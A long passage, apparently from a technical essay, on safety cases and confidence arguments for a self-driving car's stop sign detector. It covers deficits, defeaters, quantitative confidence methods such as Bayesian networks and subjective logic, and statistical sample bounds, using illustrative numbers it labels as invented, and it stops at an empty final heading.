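The BSI guide gives no counts of its real and synthetic images of heavy rain. Suppose the development data include 300 images of stop signs in heavy rain, 12 of them real photographs. The verification data include 20 more real photographs, and the detector finds the sign in 19 of them.

Here are two ways to fill in the confidence pattern for this deficit, with invented results:

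| Part of the pattern | Empty version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The data include all levels of rain. | The detector found the sign in 19 of 20 real verification images. Only 12 of the 300 development images are real. |
| Deficit | Heavy-rain data are limited. | All 20 images show signs less than 50 metres away in daylight. We do not know how the detector performs at night or between 50 and 80 metres. |
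| Counter-evidence | We have had no reports of failures in heavy rain. | We looked for some. On a test track with artificial rain, the detector found signs in 97% of daytime frames within 50 metres, but in 81% between 50 and 80 metres. |
| Sensitivity | Heavy rain is rare. | High. Nothing else in the car detects stop signs. |
| Decision | Accepted. We will monitor performance after release. | Not accepted. The car will not drive itself in heavy rain until the detector passes a new trial by day and by night. |

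Every statement in the empty version could be true, but a lack of reported failures is not evidence if nobody has used the detector in heavy rain. The 19 successes out of 20 are weak evidence, since a detector that finds only 85% of signs would do at least that well 18% of the time.

A safety case can be sensitive to heavy rain even if heavy rain is rare. Suppose a fleet encounters 10,000 stop signs, 200 of them in heavy rain. If the detector completely misses one sign in 50 in heavy rain and one in 10,000 otherwise, it will miss about four signs in heavy rain and one in all other weather. Heavy rain would then account for 2% of the signs and about 80% of the misses.

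Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues list four ways to mitigate a deficit. Applied to heavy rain, they might look like this:

| What the team changes | Possible response to the heavy-rain deficit |
|---|---|
| The system's design | Add a map of known stop signs, so that the car slows down even if the detector misses one |
| The system's operation | Prevent automated driving in heavy rain |
| The safety argument | Add an independent source of evidence, such as the track trial |
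| The evidence for confidence | Collect more real images, or show that results in synthetic rain predict results in real rain |

Changing the design or the operation changes how the car behaves, whereas the team only learns more about the existing car from new evidence. In this example, the evidence was unfavorable.

Restricting operation also creates a new deficit, because the car now has to recognise heavy rain in time. The team has to add an entry for the rain sensor. This is still progress if the sensor is easier to test than the detector.

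### Deficits that nobody has identified

A team cannot list deficits it has not noticed, so its list of deficits may be incomplete in the same way as a list of attributes. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues want teams to identify deficits "as completely as practicable", but their pattern does not develop the claim that a team has done so. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) warns that existing techniques may not cover every category of deficit.

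ACPs at least give the search some structure, because engineers can go from link to link and ask what would make each assertion false. They can also use a checklist of known problems, such as *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), but neither method shows whether the search is complete.

A more recent example shows how little a confidence argument can establish about whether a list is complete. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) returns to the insulin pump, whose hazard log begins with low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The engineers then add a fourth hazard, allergic reaction, after a report from earlier pumps. To justify confidence that the log is complete, they argue that the process for identifying hazards was rigorous, clearly defined and correctly followed, that experienced people took part, and that reviewers checked the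 log thoroughly.

The updated log still omits electric shock, one of the five hazards in the 2011 version of the example. Both versions are simplified illustrations, so the omission is not a criticism of a real pump. Comparing the two lists reveals the omission immediately, but everything the engineers say about their process could be true even though their list lacks a hazard from an earlier paper on the same kind of device.

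Hawkins also allows for hazards discovered during use. An *operational claim point* links the safety argument to a separate argument about how people operate the system. Here, the separate argument is that users know how to report new hazards and have the tools to do so. Like field monitoring of vehicles, such reporting can improve the hazard list only after release.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby put completeness in a more prominent place. Their approach, Assurance 2.0, requires each step of the main argument to be deductive, so that the claim must be true if everything supporting it is true. As Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain, most steps need a *side-claim* to achieve this. With sub-claims S₁ to Sₙ, side-claim W and conclusion C, a step has the form

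W and S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ together imply C.

For the stop sign detector, each S could be the claim that the detector meets its target in one listed condition, and C the claim that it meets the target throughout the ODD. W would have to be the claim that the list covers everything in the ODD that matters. If W is unsupported, so is C. This makes the list's completeness part of the main argument, where a reviewer is less likely to miss it than in a separate confidence argument.

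Assurance 2.0 makes the weak point easier to see but does not remove it. For a list of hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting the side-claim with evidence that a team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis, which is much the same process argument as in the insulin pump example. They also write mainly about conventional systems and expect near-complete understanding of how a system works, which engineers do not have for a large neural network.

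### Defeaters and the decision to stop looking

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim or inference might be false. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes *rebutting* defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from *undercutting* defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. "The detector missed 19% of distant signs in the rain trial" rebuts the claim that it finds 95% of them. "Most of the heavy-rain images are synthetic" undercuts the claim, because the detector may work well in real rain but the images do not show that it does. A defeater can also concern the scope of an argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), one possible defeater for an argument about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks is that the argument considers only monetary harm.

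Bloomfield and Rushby want the case for a system to be *indefeasible*, meaning that developers have considered and countered all credible objections so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that could change the decision. This gives teams a rule for when to stop gathering evidence. Before the rain trial, the stop sign team should have asked whether any plausible result would make it postpone or restrict the release. Some plausible results would have, so the team had more work to do. If no plausible result could change the decision, the trial might be a waste of money.

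In Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater also makes the claim it challenges formally unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the safety case. The team can then refute the defeater, change the argument or the system, or accept the defeater as a *residual doubt*. The 2011 proposal has no comparable rule for carrying an unresolved deficit up to the top claim.

The people who decide whether a doubt is acceptable may also be the people who would have to pay to resolve it. Once they classify a defeater as residual, the logical assessment ignores it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require them to show that its risk is below a threshold of concern. They also require a limit on the total risk, because many minor doubts can add up to an intolerable one.

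The limit on the total matters a great deal for data. Suppose a team accepts thin coverage in 60 cells, each with a 1% chance of hiding a serious failure. If these chances are independent, there is a 45% chance that at least one cell hides one. If the same image generator filled all 60 cells, its faults could affect many of them. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues recommend checking whether different parts of a safety argument share a deficit. A team that approved the cells one at a time would miss a shared deficit.

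Someone still has to set the threshold, and the best safeguard is probably an assessor with no stake in the release date. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, propose that assessors finish with a "sentencing statement" that records their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision on deployment. Assessors may also commission their own analyses. For the stop sign detector, an independent test drive in heavy rain would be more useful than rereading the team's reasons for accepting the gap.

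### Recording a gap instead of closing it

A team can produce a tidy register of accepted deficits without making its car any safer. Safety cases had this problem before ACPs existed. Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 found that a carefully prepared safety case would have prevented it. Hawkins quotes the review as saying that the actual safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise".

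Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues cited the review to support separating the two arguments, because this keeps the main argument focused on risk. But people can treat a confidence argument as paperwork too. Hawkins's 2025 paper concludes that better notation will not solve the problem and concentrates on how and when engineers write the safety case. It also responds to Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, who argues that their authors look for evidence of safety and often start after the design is finished.

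The method has six stages. Developers write one level of the safety argument, list significant challenges to it, choose a response to each and carry out the responses before they write the next level. People outside the development team review the case at intervals, and after release the operators watch for counter-evidence. There are five possible responses to a challenge:

- rebut it
- change the system or the safety argument
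- write a confidence argument
- write an operational argument
- require monitoring

The method's main advantage is that it can bring out problems early. If the stop sign team raises the shortage of heavy-rain images when it first writes its robustness claim, it can schedule recording drives for wet weather. If the shortage comes up a week before release, the easiest response is to write a paragraph accepting it. The method still allows that response, and a team under pressure could answer most challenges with confidence arguments and promises to monitor. Hawkins illustrates the method only with the pump and leaves trials on more complex systems to future work.

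In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a card meant to make recorded doubts, or defeaters, more specific. They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, and found that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work." The card has fields for the affected claim, the rationale, the reviewers' expertise, the event that triggers the problem, the mitigation and its limits, any residual risk, and a status such as open, mitigated or residual. A card for heavy rain could list a new camera or a launch in a wetter region as a reason to reconsider the decision.

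One example is a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. According to the card, the sensors can disagree when an object is partly hidden or when there is radar clutter. The mitigation keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which should help with glare but does nothing about radar clutter. The card lists a residual risk and marks the defeater as open. Having the problem and the mitigation on the same page lets a reviewer spot the mismatch but does not fix it.

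Gohar and colleagues warn that teams could still engage in "defeater hacking", leaving out awkward doubts or concentrating on trivial ones to make a safety case look robust. They tried the cards in two case studies but have not studied how other engineers use them, so there is no evidence yet that cards lead teams to close more gaps. Reviewers could look for such evidence in any project by counting how many recorded deficits led to a change in the data, the model, the car or its ODD. If a team has recorded 40 deficits and changed nothing, reviewers should doubt that it was looking for problems serious enough to delay the release.

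## Putting a number on confidence

A reviewer who reads that a team has "accepted" a shortage of heavy-rain images cannot tell whether the team is nearly certain that its detector works in heavy rain or just thinks it probably does. A number would show the difference. Confidence of 90% in a claim usually means that the assessor thinks the claim is 90% likely to be true. This is a subjective probability, which nobody can obtain by counting, because a claim such as "the attribute list contains everything that matters" is either true or false.

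Readers can easily mistake a confidence number for a failure rate. Diemert and Weber (2025) warn in *Certus* that non-experts may take 0.93 confidence to mean a 0.07 probability of system failure. If the claim is that a detector misses at most 5% of signs, 93% confidence means there is a 7% chance that it misses more, without specifying how many more.

### From the evidence to the top claim

Assessors usually put numbers on the evidence and assumptions at the bottom of an argument and calculate upwards. If the parent claim is true only when all n sub-claims are true, and the sub-claims are independent, the calculation is a product:

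conf(parent) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

If the sub-claims may depend on each other, assessors can add up the doubts instead, where each doubt d is 1 − c:

doubt(parent) ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

This limit holds however the sub-claims are related. If the team that accepted thin coverage in 60 cells has a 1% doubt about each, multiplying the individual confidences gives an overall confidence of 55%, while subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives at least 40%.

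Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, withdraw their earlier general recommendation of these two formulas, because both give very low numbers at the top of any large argument. They now choose a formula according to how the sub-claims support the parent. Their example has three sub-claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the sub-claims support the parent | Formula | Result |
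|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and they may be related in any way | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃) | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | 61.2% |
| All must hold, and each builds on the one before | c₁ × P(second given first) × P(third given both), here 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76.1% |
| Each deals with a different share of the concerns | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 86.5% |
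| Each supports the whole parent claim independently | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | 99.7% |

The choice of formula can therefore matter more than the numbers that go into it.

The weighted average is the natural choice for a list of conditions or hazards, but it can overstate the chance that the system handles all of them. In another of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from a second and 10% from everything else, with confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% that the system deals with each. The weighted average is 90.5%, which is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the system copes with one dangerous situation drawn according to the weights. But the chance that it copes with all three kinds cannot exceed 80%, the confidence in the weakest sub-claim. For the 60 cells, the average is 99%, but the chance that the detector meets its target in every cell is 55% if the cells are independent.

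The last formula in the table is for evidence that backs up other evidence. If testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and a separate analysis gives 90%, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. This assumes the two kinds of evidence fail independently. If both rely on the same attribute list, both may miss the same problem, and confidence could be as low as 95%.

A Bayesian network can represent such a shared cause. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow marks a dependence, with a table of probabilities for every node. Suppose that a detector's performance in rain and at night both depend on whether the labels are good, which the team thinks is 90% likely. With good labels, the detector has a 98% chance of meeting its target in rain and the same chance at night. With bad labels, each chance is 40%. Each claim therefore has a probability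 of 92.2%, and multiplying the two as if they were independent gives 85.0% for both. The network gives 88.0%, because the claims tend to be true or false together. This also makes the chance that both are false 3.6%, about six times the figure calculated by assuming independence.

Somebody has to fill in all those tables, and mistakes are hard to spot. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the method with a four-node network for software testing, using numbers they describe as "plucked from the air". They report a 33.07% chance that incorrect software passes its tests. But their table gives that chance as 5% with a correct test oracle (the standard that decides whether a test has passed) and 30% with a bad one, so the overall chance cannot be above 30%. The published table and the software model apparently used different inputs.

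### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, NASA, 2016) examined 12 published methods. Five used Bayesian networks and one used weighted averages. The other six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, which let an assessor leave some belief uncommitted instead of dividing it all between true and false.

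They first tried to reproduce each method's published example, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. They found counterexamples to nine methods. For two of the remaining three, they had no worked example they could replicate, and the third's example was unsuitable for building a counterexample.

In one counterexample, a system had 21 hazards, and the evidence for one of them changed from good to very bad. The calculated support for the claim that all hazards were under control fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, because the good evidence about the other 20 masked the change. Graydon and Holloway then relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, and the support fell to 0.079, even though neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

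Engineers who divide conditions into cells face the same problem. If confidence is a plain average over cells, a team can raise it by splitting well-tested daytime conditions into smaller cells. In Bloomfield and Rushby's similar example, two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but replacing the first with ten at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived because an argument should divide naturally into its parts. Attribute grids have no natural divisions, so this reply does not help much. Teams could solve the problem by weighting the cells and dividing a cell's weight among its parts when they split it.

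Only two of the 12 methods came with an empirical test. In one test, about 30 master's students assessed steps in arguments, and the researchers compared their answers with the method's. The typical difference was about one category on a five-point scale, but when students judged the same step twice, their own two answers differed by almost as much. In the other test, 13 of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that there was no plausible justification for relying on any of the methods to decide which critical systems to deploy. They did not dispute the underlying probability theory.

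### An incomplete list of hazards

Their most relevant counterexample for data is about whether a hazard list is complete. In the original example, the argument is that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. Confidence that they have done so is 90%, and confidence that the list is complete is 85%. From these figures, a Bayesian network gives 89.460% confidence that the system is safe.

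Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Confidence in safety rose to 89.996% when they set this value to 99.9%, and fell to 86.404% when they set it to 0.1%. Someone almost certain that the list was missing hazards would therefore still be about 86% confident that the system was safe.

The cause is a table in the network, whose creators called its values "very arbitrary". It gives the premises at least an 80% chance of being adequate even if the list is incomplete. If c is the confidence in the list, all three results fit the formula

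conf(safe) = 0.9c + q(1 − c), with q = 0.864.

Here q is the chance that the system is safe if the list is incomplete. Since q is almost 0.9, changing c makes hardly any difference.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer the example in two steps. Assessors first check whether the argument is logically sound, which requires them to accept the side-claim that the list is complete. Only then do they calculate, multiplying confidence in the sub-claims by confidence in the side-claim. This gives 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5% for the original example and 0.9 × 0.999 = 89.9% for the optimistic one. They reject the pessimistic case before any calculation, because nobody could accept a side-claim with so little support. (They give its confidence as 0.01%, but only NASA's figure of 0.1% produces 86.404%.)

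Both extremes are easy to judge. A harder case is an attribute list that reviewers think is 60% likely to be adequate, with 90% confidence that the detector meets its target in all the listed conditions:

| Confidence in the list | Bayesian network | Bloomfield and Rushby |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 60% | 88.6% | 54%, if assessors accept the argument as sound |
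| 0.1% | 86.404% | Rejected |

It is unclear whether the team should calculate the 54% at all. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate at 85% and reject at 0.01%, but set no cut-off between them. They do require an argument to be indefeasible, which it can hardly be if it relies on a list with a 40% chance of being inadequate. The team should therefore probably go back to the list instead of reporting a number. In that case, the yes-or-no check on soundness decides the matter without the calculation.

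If the team does calculate, 54% is the lowest possible answer, because multiplying by c is the same as setting q to zero. Zero is correct if "inadequate" means that the list omits a condition in which the detector misses its target. If it means only that the list omits something relevant to safety, zero is too low, since the detector may still meet its target in the omitted conditions. With q at 50%, the answer is 74%.

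The team could get some evidence about q from its own records. If it added ten conditions to the list late in the project, and the detector already met its target in seven of them, a single missing condition might have a 70% chance of being harmless. Then q would be about 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, and confidence would be 79%. This estimate is rough, because the conditions a team eventually notices may differ from those it never notices, but it is better than an arbitrary table or an automatic zero.

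The same zero leads to an odd result in Bloomfield and Rushby's testing example. They multiply the 99.5% confidence from two kinds of evidence, testing and analysis, by 90% confidence that the two are diverse enough, which gives 89.5%. Testing alone gave 95%, so adding good evidence lowered the confidence. If the analysis added nothing, the team would still have its tests, and counting them gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.05%.

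### Opinions that leave room for ignorance

A confidence of 60% in an attribute list could mean that reviewers searched hard and found serious omissions as well as good coverage, or that hardly anyone has looked. Subjective logic, a system developed by Audun Jøsang, can distinguish the two. It replaces the single number with an opinion made up of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. A base rate a, usually 0.5, determines how to count the uncertainty when someone needs one number:

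expected probability = b + a × u.

The reviewers who searched hard might hold the opinion (0.6, 0.4, 0), and those who hardly looked might hold (0.2, 0, 0.8). Both opinions have an expected probability of 60%, but the first team needs to repair its list and the second needs to examine its own.

Assessors can also calculate an opinion from r favourable and s unfavourable observations:

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W),

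where W is usually 2. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply this to a network that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so the denominator is 2,442 and the opinion is

b = 0.9558, d = 0.0434, u = 0.0008.

The uncertainty is tiny only because the sample is large. The formula does not account for where the images came from, so u would still be 0.0008 if all 2,440 cones stood on one road on one sunny afternoon. If someone copied every image ten times, u would fall to 0.00008 without any new information being added.

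The belief of 0.9558 is almost exactly the share of cones that the detector found, not the probability that the detector meets a requirement. It would be the same whether the requirement was to find 95% of cones or 97%. If we treat the detections as independent and start from a uniform prior, these results give about a 93% chance that the true detection rate is at least 95%, and well under a 0.1% chance that it is at least 97%. An assessor who enters 0.9558 as belief in the claim "the detector is good enough" has not specified what detection rate would be good enough.

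Herd and Heinemann recognise that the count leaves out doubts about the data set's quality, and they add extra uncertainty by hand. One way to do this is to multiply belief and disbelief by a trust factor and assign the remainder to uncertainty:

| Trust in the data set | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 95.6% |
| 80% | 0.765 | 0.035 | 0.201 | 86.5% |
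| 50% | 0.478 | 0.022 | 0.500 | 72.8% |

Thousands of test results determine the first row, but the other rows depend mostly on one person's judgement of the data. Label checks, duplicate searches and coverage counts can inform that judgement, but no formula turns them into a trust factor.

### Updating the opinion while the system runs

The opinion about the cone detector then changes as the vehicle drives. A monitor checks each camera frame and records a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, Herd and Heinemann turn the counts into a new opinion using the same formulas. Ten frames without a violation give (0.833, 0, 0.167), and ten frames with three violations give (0.583, 0.250, 0.167).

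They combine this with the existing opinion in two steps. First they fuse the two opinions, in effect adding up the observations behind them. Then they apply a penalty that moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations. Confidence therefore builds gradually over frames without violations and drops at once after a violation. They chose this over ordinary Bayesian updating, which would treat three bad frames as three observations among thousands.

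The doubt that someone added by hand also determines how fast the opinion recovers. Suppose that a window with three violations moves a quarter of the belief to disbelief:

| Starting opinion | Belief at the start | Belief after the bad window | Clean frames needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete trust in the data | 0.956 | 0.716 | More than 11,000 |
| 80% trust in the data | 0.765 | 0.549 | About 20 |

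(For the first row, recovery means returning to a belief of 0.95.) With complete trust, the old test results outweigh new frames so heavily that the penalty lasts for a very long time. With 80% trust, about a second of good driving could erase the effect of three serious failures. Neither recovery rate is based on evidence about how quickly confidence in a detector should return.

The monitor also counts a frame with no cones in it as a success, so an hour of driving on a motorway without cones could steadily increase confidence in the vehicle's cone detection. Frames without cones should leave the opinion unchanged. Consecutive frames usually show the same cones, so ten of them contain much less information than ten separate encounters. Herd and Heinemann assume that successive windows are independent and plan to relax this assumption.

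Their monitor has the cones' true positions because it runs in a simulator. On a real road, it would need another way to find missed cones, such as lidar or a map of the construction site. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't need objects' true positions. For an automated parking system, it puts measurements such as fog and light levels into a Bayesian network that estimates how far to trust the object detector. The estimate can respond to fog immediately, but it depends on which conditions the network includes.

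### Calculating confidence for a whole argument

Most safety arguments contain several kinds of reasoning, so an assessor needs a rule for each link. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, assign an opinion to every goal, assumption and piece of evidence in a GSN diagram, and an operation to every relation between them:

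| Relation in the argument | Operation in subjective logic |
|---|---|
| The parent needs all its sub-claims | Multiplication, the equivalent of AND |
| Any one sub-claim is enough | Co-multiplication, the equivalent of OR |
| Independent evidence supports the same claim | Cumulative fusion, which reduces uncertainty |
| Related evidence supports the same claim | Averaging fusion |
| A premise supports a conclusion, or a claim depends on an assumption | Conditional deduction |

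Conditional deduction also requires one opinion on how far to believe the conclusion if the premise is true, and another if the premise is false. The second opinion is q again, so anyone who uses the method has to state it explicitly. In their example, Herd and colleagues choose total disbelief for every support link when the premise is false. Making the same choice for the attribute list, with 60% belief and 40% disbelief, gives 54%, the same result as Bloomfield and Rushby's multiplication.

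The example argument has seven goals and three pieces of evidence. For each support link, belief in the conclusion is 0.95 if the premise is true, with 0.05 uncertainty. Even with total belief in all the evidence, belief in the top goal is only 0.86, because each inference adds uncertainty. With more realistic evidence, the top opinion is 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. Lowering belief in the assumption attached to the top goal lowers confidence in that goal. A team could use this to see how much its safety case depends on an assumption such as "the hazard list is complete".

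The results still depend on the assessor choosing the right operation. Multiplication and cumulative fusion require evidence from separate sources. Herd and colleagues point out that real arguments often don't meet this requirement, for instance when several performance measures come from the same data set. If an assessor fuses the cone detector's results with a second measure from the same images as if they were independent, the calculated uncertainty falls by about half. Averaging fusion avoids this, but the assessor may not be able to tell from the diagram that the two measures share images. The researchers leave treating shared evidence systematically to future work.

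### What practitioners think of the numbers

Engineers who write safety cases rarely use quantitative confidence methods. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners from their professional networks. Two had used a quantitative method on a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and the others had no opinion or gave unclear answers. All 19 relied on review, and 12 had used defeaters. The sample is small and may not be typical.

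Many of their objections were practical. One participant imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86% confident that a system would not harm anyone, and then having to prove the figure. Others doubted that experts could turn their knowledge into reliable inputs, or asked whose numbers to trust when two experts disagreed. Some thought an unfounded number was worse than none, because managers who were used to reliable figures elsewhere in engineering might believe it.

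The work involved is another obstacle. Diemert and colleagues mention an industrial safety case with about 500 nodes, and a Dempster–Shafer method that needs four inputs for each item at the bottom of an argument and three more for each parent. A case of that size would need well over a thousand judgements. Most practitioners would have little reason to make them, since only six of the 19 said they had used any confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy.

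*Certus* replaces the numbers with words. It is a small programming language in which assessors rate their confidence on a scale from "zero" to "certain" and write rules for combining the ratings. Each word covers a range with gradual boundaries, so "high" fully includes values from 0.6 to 0.8 and partly includes those just outside. This avoids arguments over whether 0.93 is acceptable and 0.92 is not. A reviewer can also read a rule such as "if either input is low, the result is low" without knowing probability theory.

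However, expressing confidence in words does not prevent a bad rule for combining the ratings. The built-in rule in *Certus* converts the ratings to scores from 0 to 6 and averages them. If a team is certain of its test results and has zero confidence in its attribute list, the average is "medium", so strong evidence can hide a missing premise, as it did in the NASA counterexamples. Diemert and Weber let users write their own rules, and a rule that returns the lower rating would be much safer for this argument.

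Before relying on any such method, a company could have several assessors apply it separately to the same safety case, then compare their results. Graydon and Holloway propose this check, among others. If one assessor arrives at 54% and another at 89%, the company should find out which input caused the difference before debating whether either figure is high enough. Agreement would not prove the method accurate, since assessors can share mistaken assumptions. A stronger test would compare past confidence ratings with later accidents and incidents, but accidents are rare and companies generally keep their safety arguments confidential.

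## What coverage contributes to a bound on failure

A claim of relative completeness can help a car's safety engineers bound a detector's failure rate, but only if they also have test results and figures for how often each condition occurs. Confidence of 90% that the detector meets its target does not show how often it will fail.

### The listed part and the unlisted share

Call each approach to a stop sign an encounter, and suppose the team has sorted the conditions on its list into m cells. Let wᵢ be the share of encounters that fall in cell i, and pᵢ an upper bound on the detector's failure rate there. Let u be the share of encounters in conditions that the team has not listed or not tested, so that the shares wᵢ and u add up to 1. The overall failure rate is the average of the rates in all these conditions, weighted by their shares. The team has no evidence about the rate in the unlisted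 or untested conditions, so the cautious choice is to set it to 1:

P(failure) ≤ w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ + u.

If the listed part comes to 0.001 and u is 0.01, the bound is 0.011. Halving the failure rate in every listed cell would lower the bound only to 0.0105, while halving u would lower it to 0.006. If the car needed a failure rate below 0.005, this evidence could not show that it met that target, even with a perfect detector.

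An encounter can belong to u even if it seems to fit a cell. If all the test images for dry days show signs on posts, a sign held by a road worker on a dry day counts towards u, because pᵢ does not apply to it.

Training data do not appear in the formula, because pᵢ stays at 1 until someone tests the detector in cell i. Coverage by the verification data lowers the bound by moving encounters from u into cells with a measured failure rate.

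### How many samples a cell needs

If the true failure rate in a cell is p, the detector has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n independent tests without a failure. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the team needs this probability to be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 5% the answer is 59 successes, and for p = 1% it is 299. Getting 59 successes in each of the 1,728 cells of the stop sign example would take 101,952 samples. That is about 85 times the 1,200 or so stop sign images the developers would have if their classes were balanced.

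Even a detector much better than required would often fall short of 59 straight successes. With a true failure rate of 1%, it would fail at least once in about 45% of cells, or some 770 of them. To allow one failure per cell, the team would need 93 samples in each.

The 101,952 samples support only a weak claim about overall failure. If every pᵢ is 5%, their weighted average is also 5%, and the team must still add u. Drawn at random from ordinary driving, 59 failure-free encounters would support the same 5% claim, and about 3,000 would support a rate below 0.1%. A random sample also includes unlisted conditions at their natural rate, so the team would not have to add u.

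The larger effort gives the team a bound for each cell, so the 5% figure for listed conditions holds no matter how the weather or roads change. The random sample supports a claim only about the mix of conditions it came from. If 2% of encounters are in heavy rain, 3,000 random encounters include about 60 of them, and hardly any in heavy rain at night with a damaged sign.

### Many bounds at once

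A 95% confidence bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and the team now relies on 1,728 of them. If the true failure rate were exactly 5% in every cell, about 84 cells would still pass with 59 straight successes, and a team that looked at only one of those cells would think it had good evidence.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted 5% by the number of bounds. It works even if the results in different cells are related.

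| Failure rate to rule out | Samples per cell, each bound taken alone | Total | Samples per cell, all bounds together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 101,952 | 204 | 352,512 |
| 1% | 299 | 516,672 | 1,040 | 1,797,120 |

The correction multiplies the testing required by about three and a half, which is modest for 1,728 simultaneous claims. Merging cells would save more, but only if the detector behaves similarly in the merged conditions.

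### Frames are not independent samples

A car at 50 km/h takes almost six seconds to cover the last 80 metres before a stop sign. At 30 frames per second, its camera records about 170 frames of the same sign in the same light. That is nearly enough to fill three cells' quotas of 59, but if graffiti causes a detection error in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next.

Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

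n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of frames per sign and ρ is the correlation between results for the same sign. With 59 frames of one sign and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is about two. The team should therefore count encounters with different signs, preferably on different roads and days. Fifty-nine synthetic versions of one photograph are no better than 59 frames of one sign.

The unit also has to match the claim. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares models that treat each mile as a trial that succeeds or fails with models of a failure rate over continuous driving. It points out that the choice of metric determines how developers should collect data and whether the data can support the model's assumptions. Requiring the detector to find the sign in 95% of frames is awkward here, because it could do so by finding 19 of 20 signs in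 every frame and missing the twentieth in all of them.

### Where the shares come from

Some shares are available from public records. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for the perception part of a self-driving system, suggests using weather bureau data for rain, visibility and sunlight, and sales statistics for the colours and shapes of other vehicles. It calls for a lower as well as an upper bound on each share, because the lower bounds on unusual conditions such as rain limit how common ordinary conditions can be. It also warns that the shares may vary with geography. However, records for single features do not give the share of a combination. For example, multiplying the share of rain by the share of darkness underestimates how often they occur together if it rains more at night.

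Errors in the estimated share of encounters in each condition can matter as much as errors in the failure rates. Suppose a detector fails in 0.1% of dry encounters and 2% of wet ones. Its overall failure rate is about 0.2% if 5% of encounters are wet, but about 0.7% if 30% are.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) addresses this problem for autonomous vehicles that move to a new setting. It treats a setting as a distribution over scenarios rather than a set of them, so two settings can have the same roads but different failure rates. Its Bayesian method lets developers reuse evidence from failure-free driving in the old setting if they can justify some confidence that the vehicle does no worse in the new one, for example because adverse scenarios are less common there. A fleet could use this argument to move from a wet region to a dry one, but would need new tests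 to move the other way.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, defines a system as acceptably safe if the probability that it meets its guarantees, weighted by how likely each input is within the ODD, reaches a set level. Burton adds that nobody can fully characterise the distribution of inputs for a task as complex as driving. In practice, teams use the measured failure rate as a proxy, which treats every test input as equally likely.

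The proxy can mislead in both directions. With the wet and dry failure rates above, a test set that is half wet would show a failure rate of about 1.05%, five times the true figure for the drier region. Verification teams that follow AMLAS look for hard cases on purpose, so their raw failure rate can be used to estimate failure on the road only after reweighting. A test set with too few hard cases makes the detector look safer than it is.

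To address this, Burton proposes combining direct measurement with three other kinds of evidence: tests of specific weaknesses in the model, measures that catch errors during operation, and measures taken during design. Burton describes the inference from this evidence to the acceptance criterion as inductive and wants the remaining "leap of faith" to be as small as possible. The paper does not calculate how large the leap is in any particular case.

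### Estimating the unlisted share

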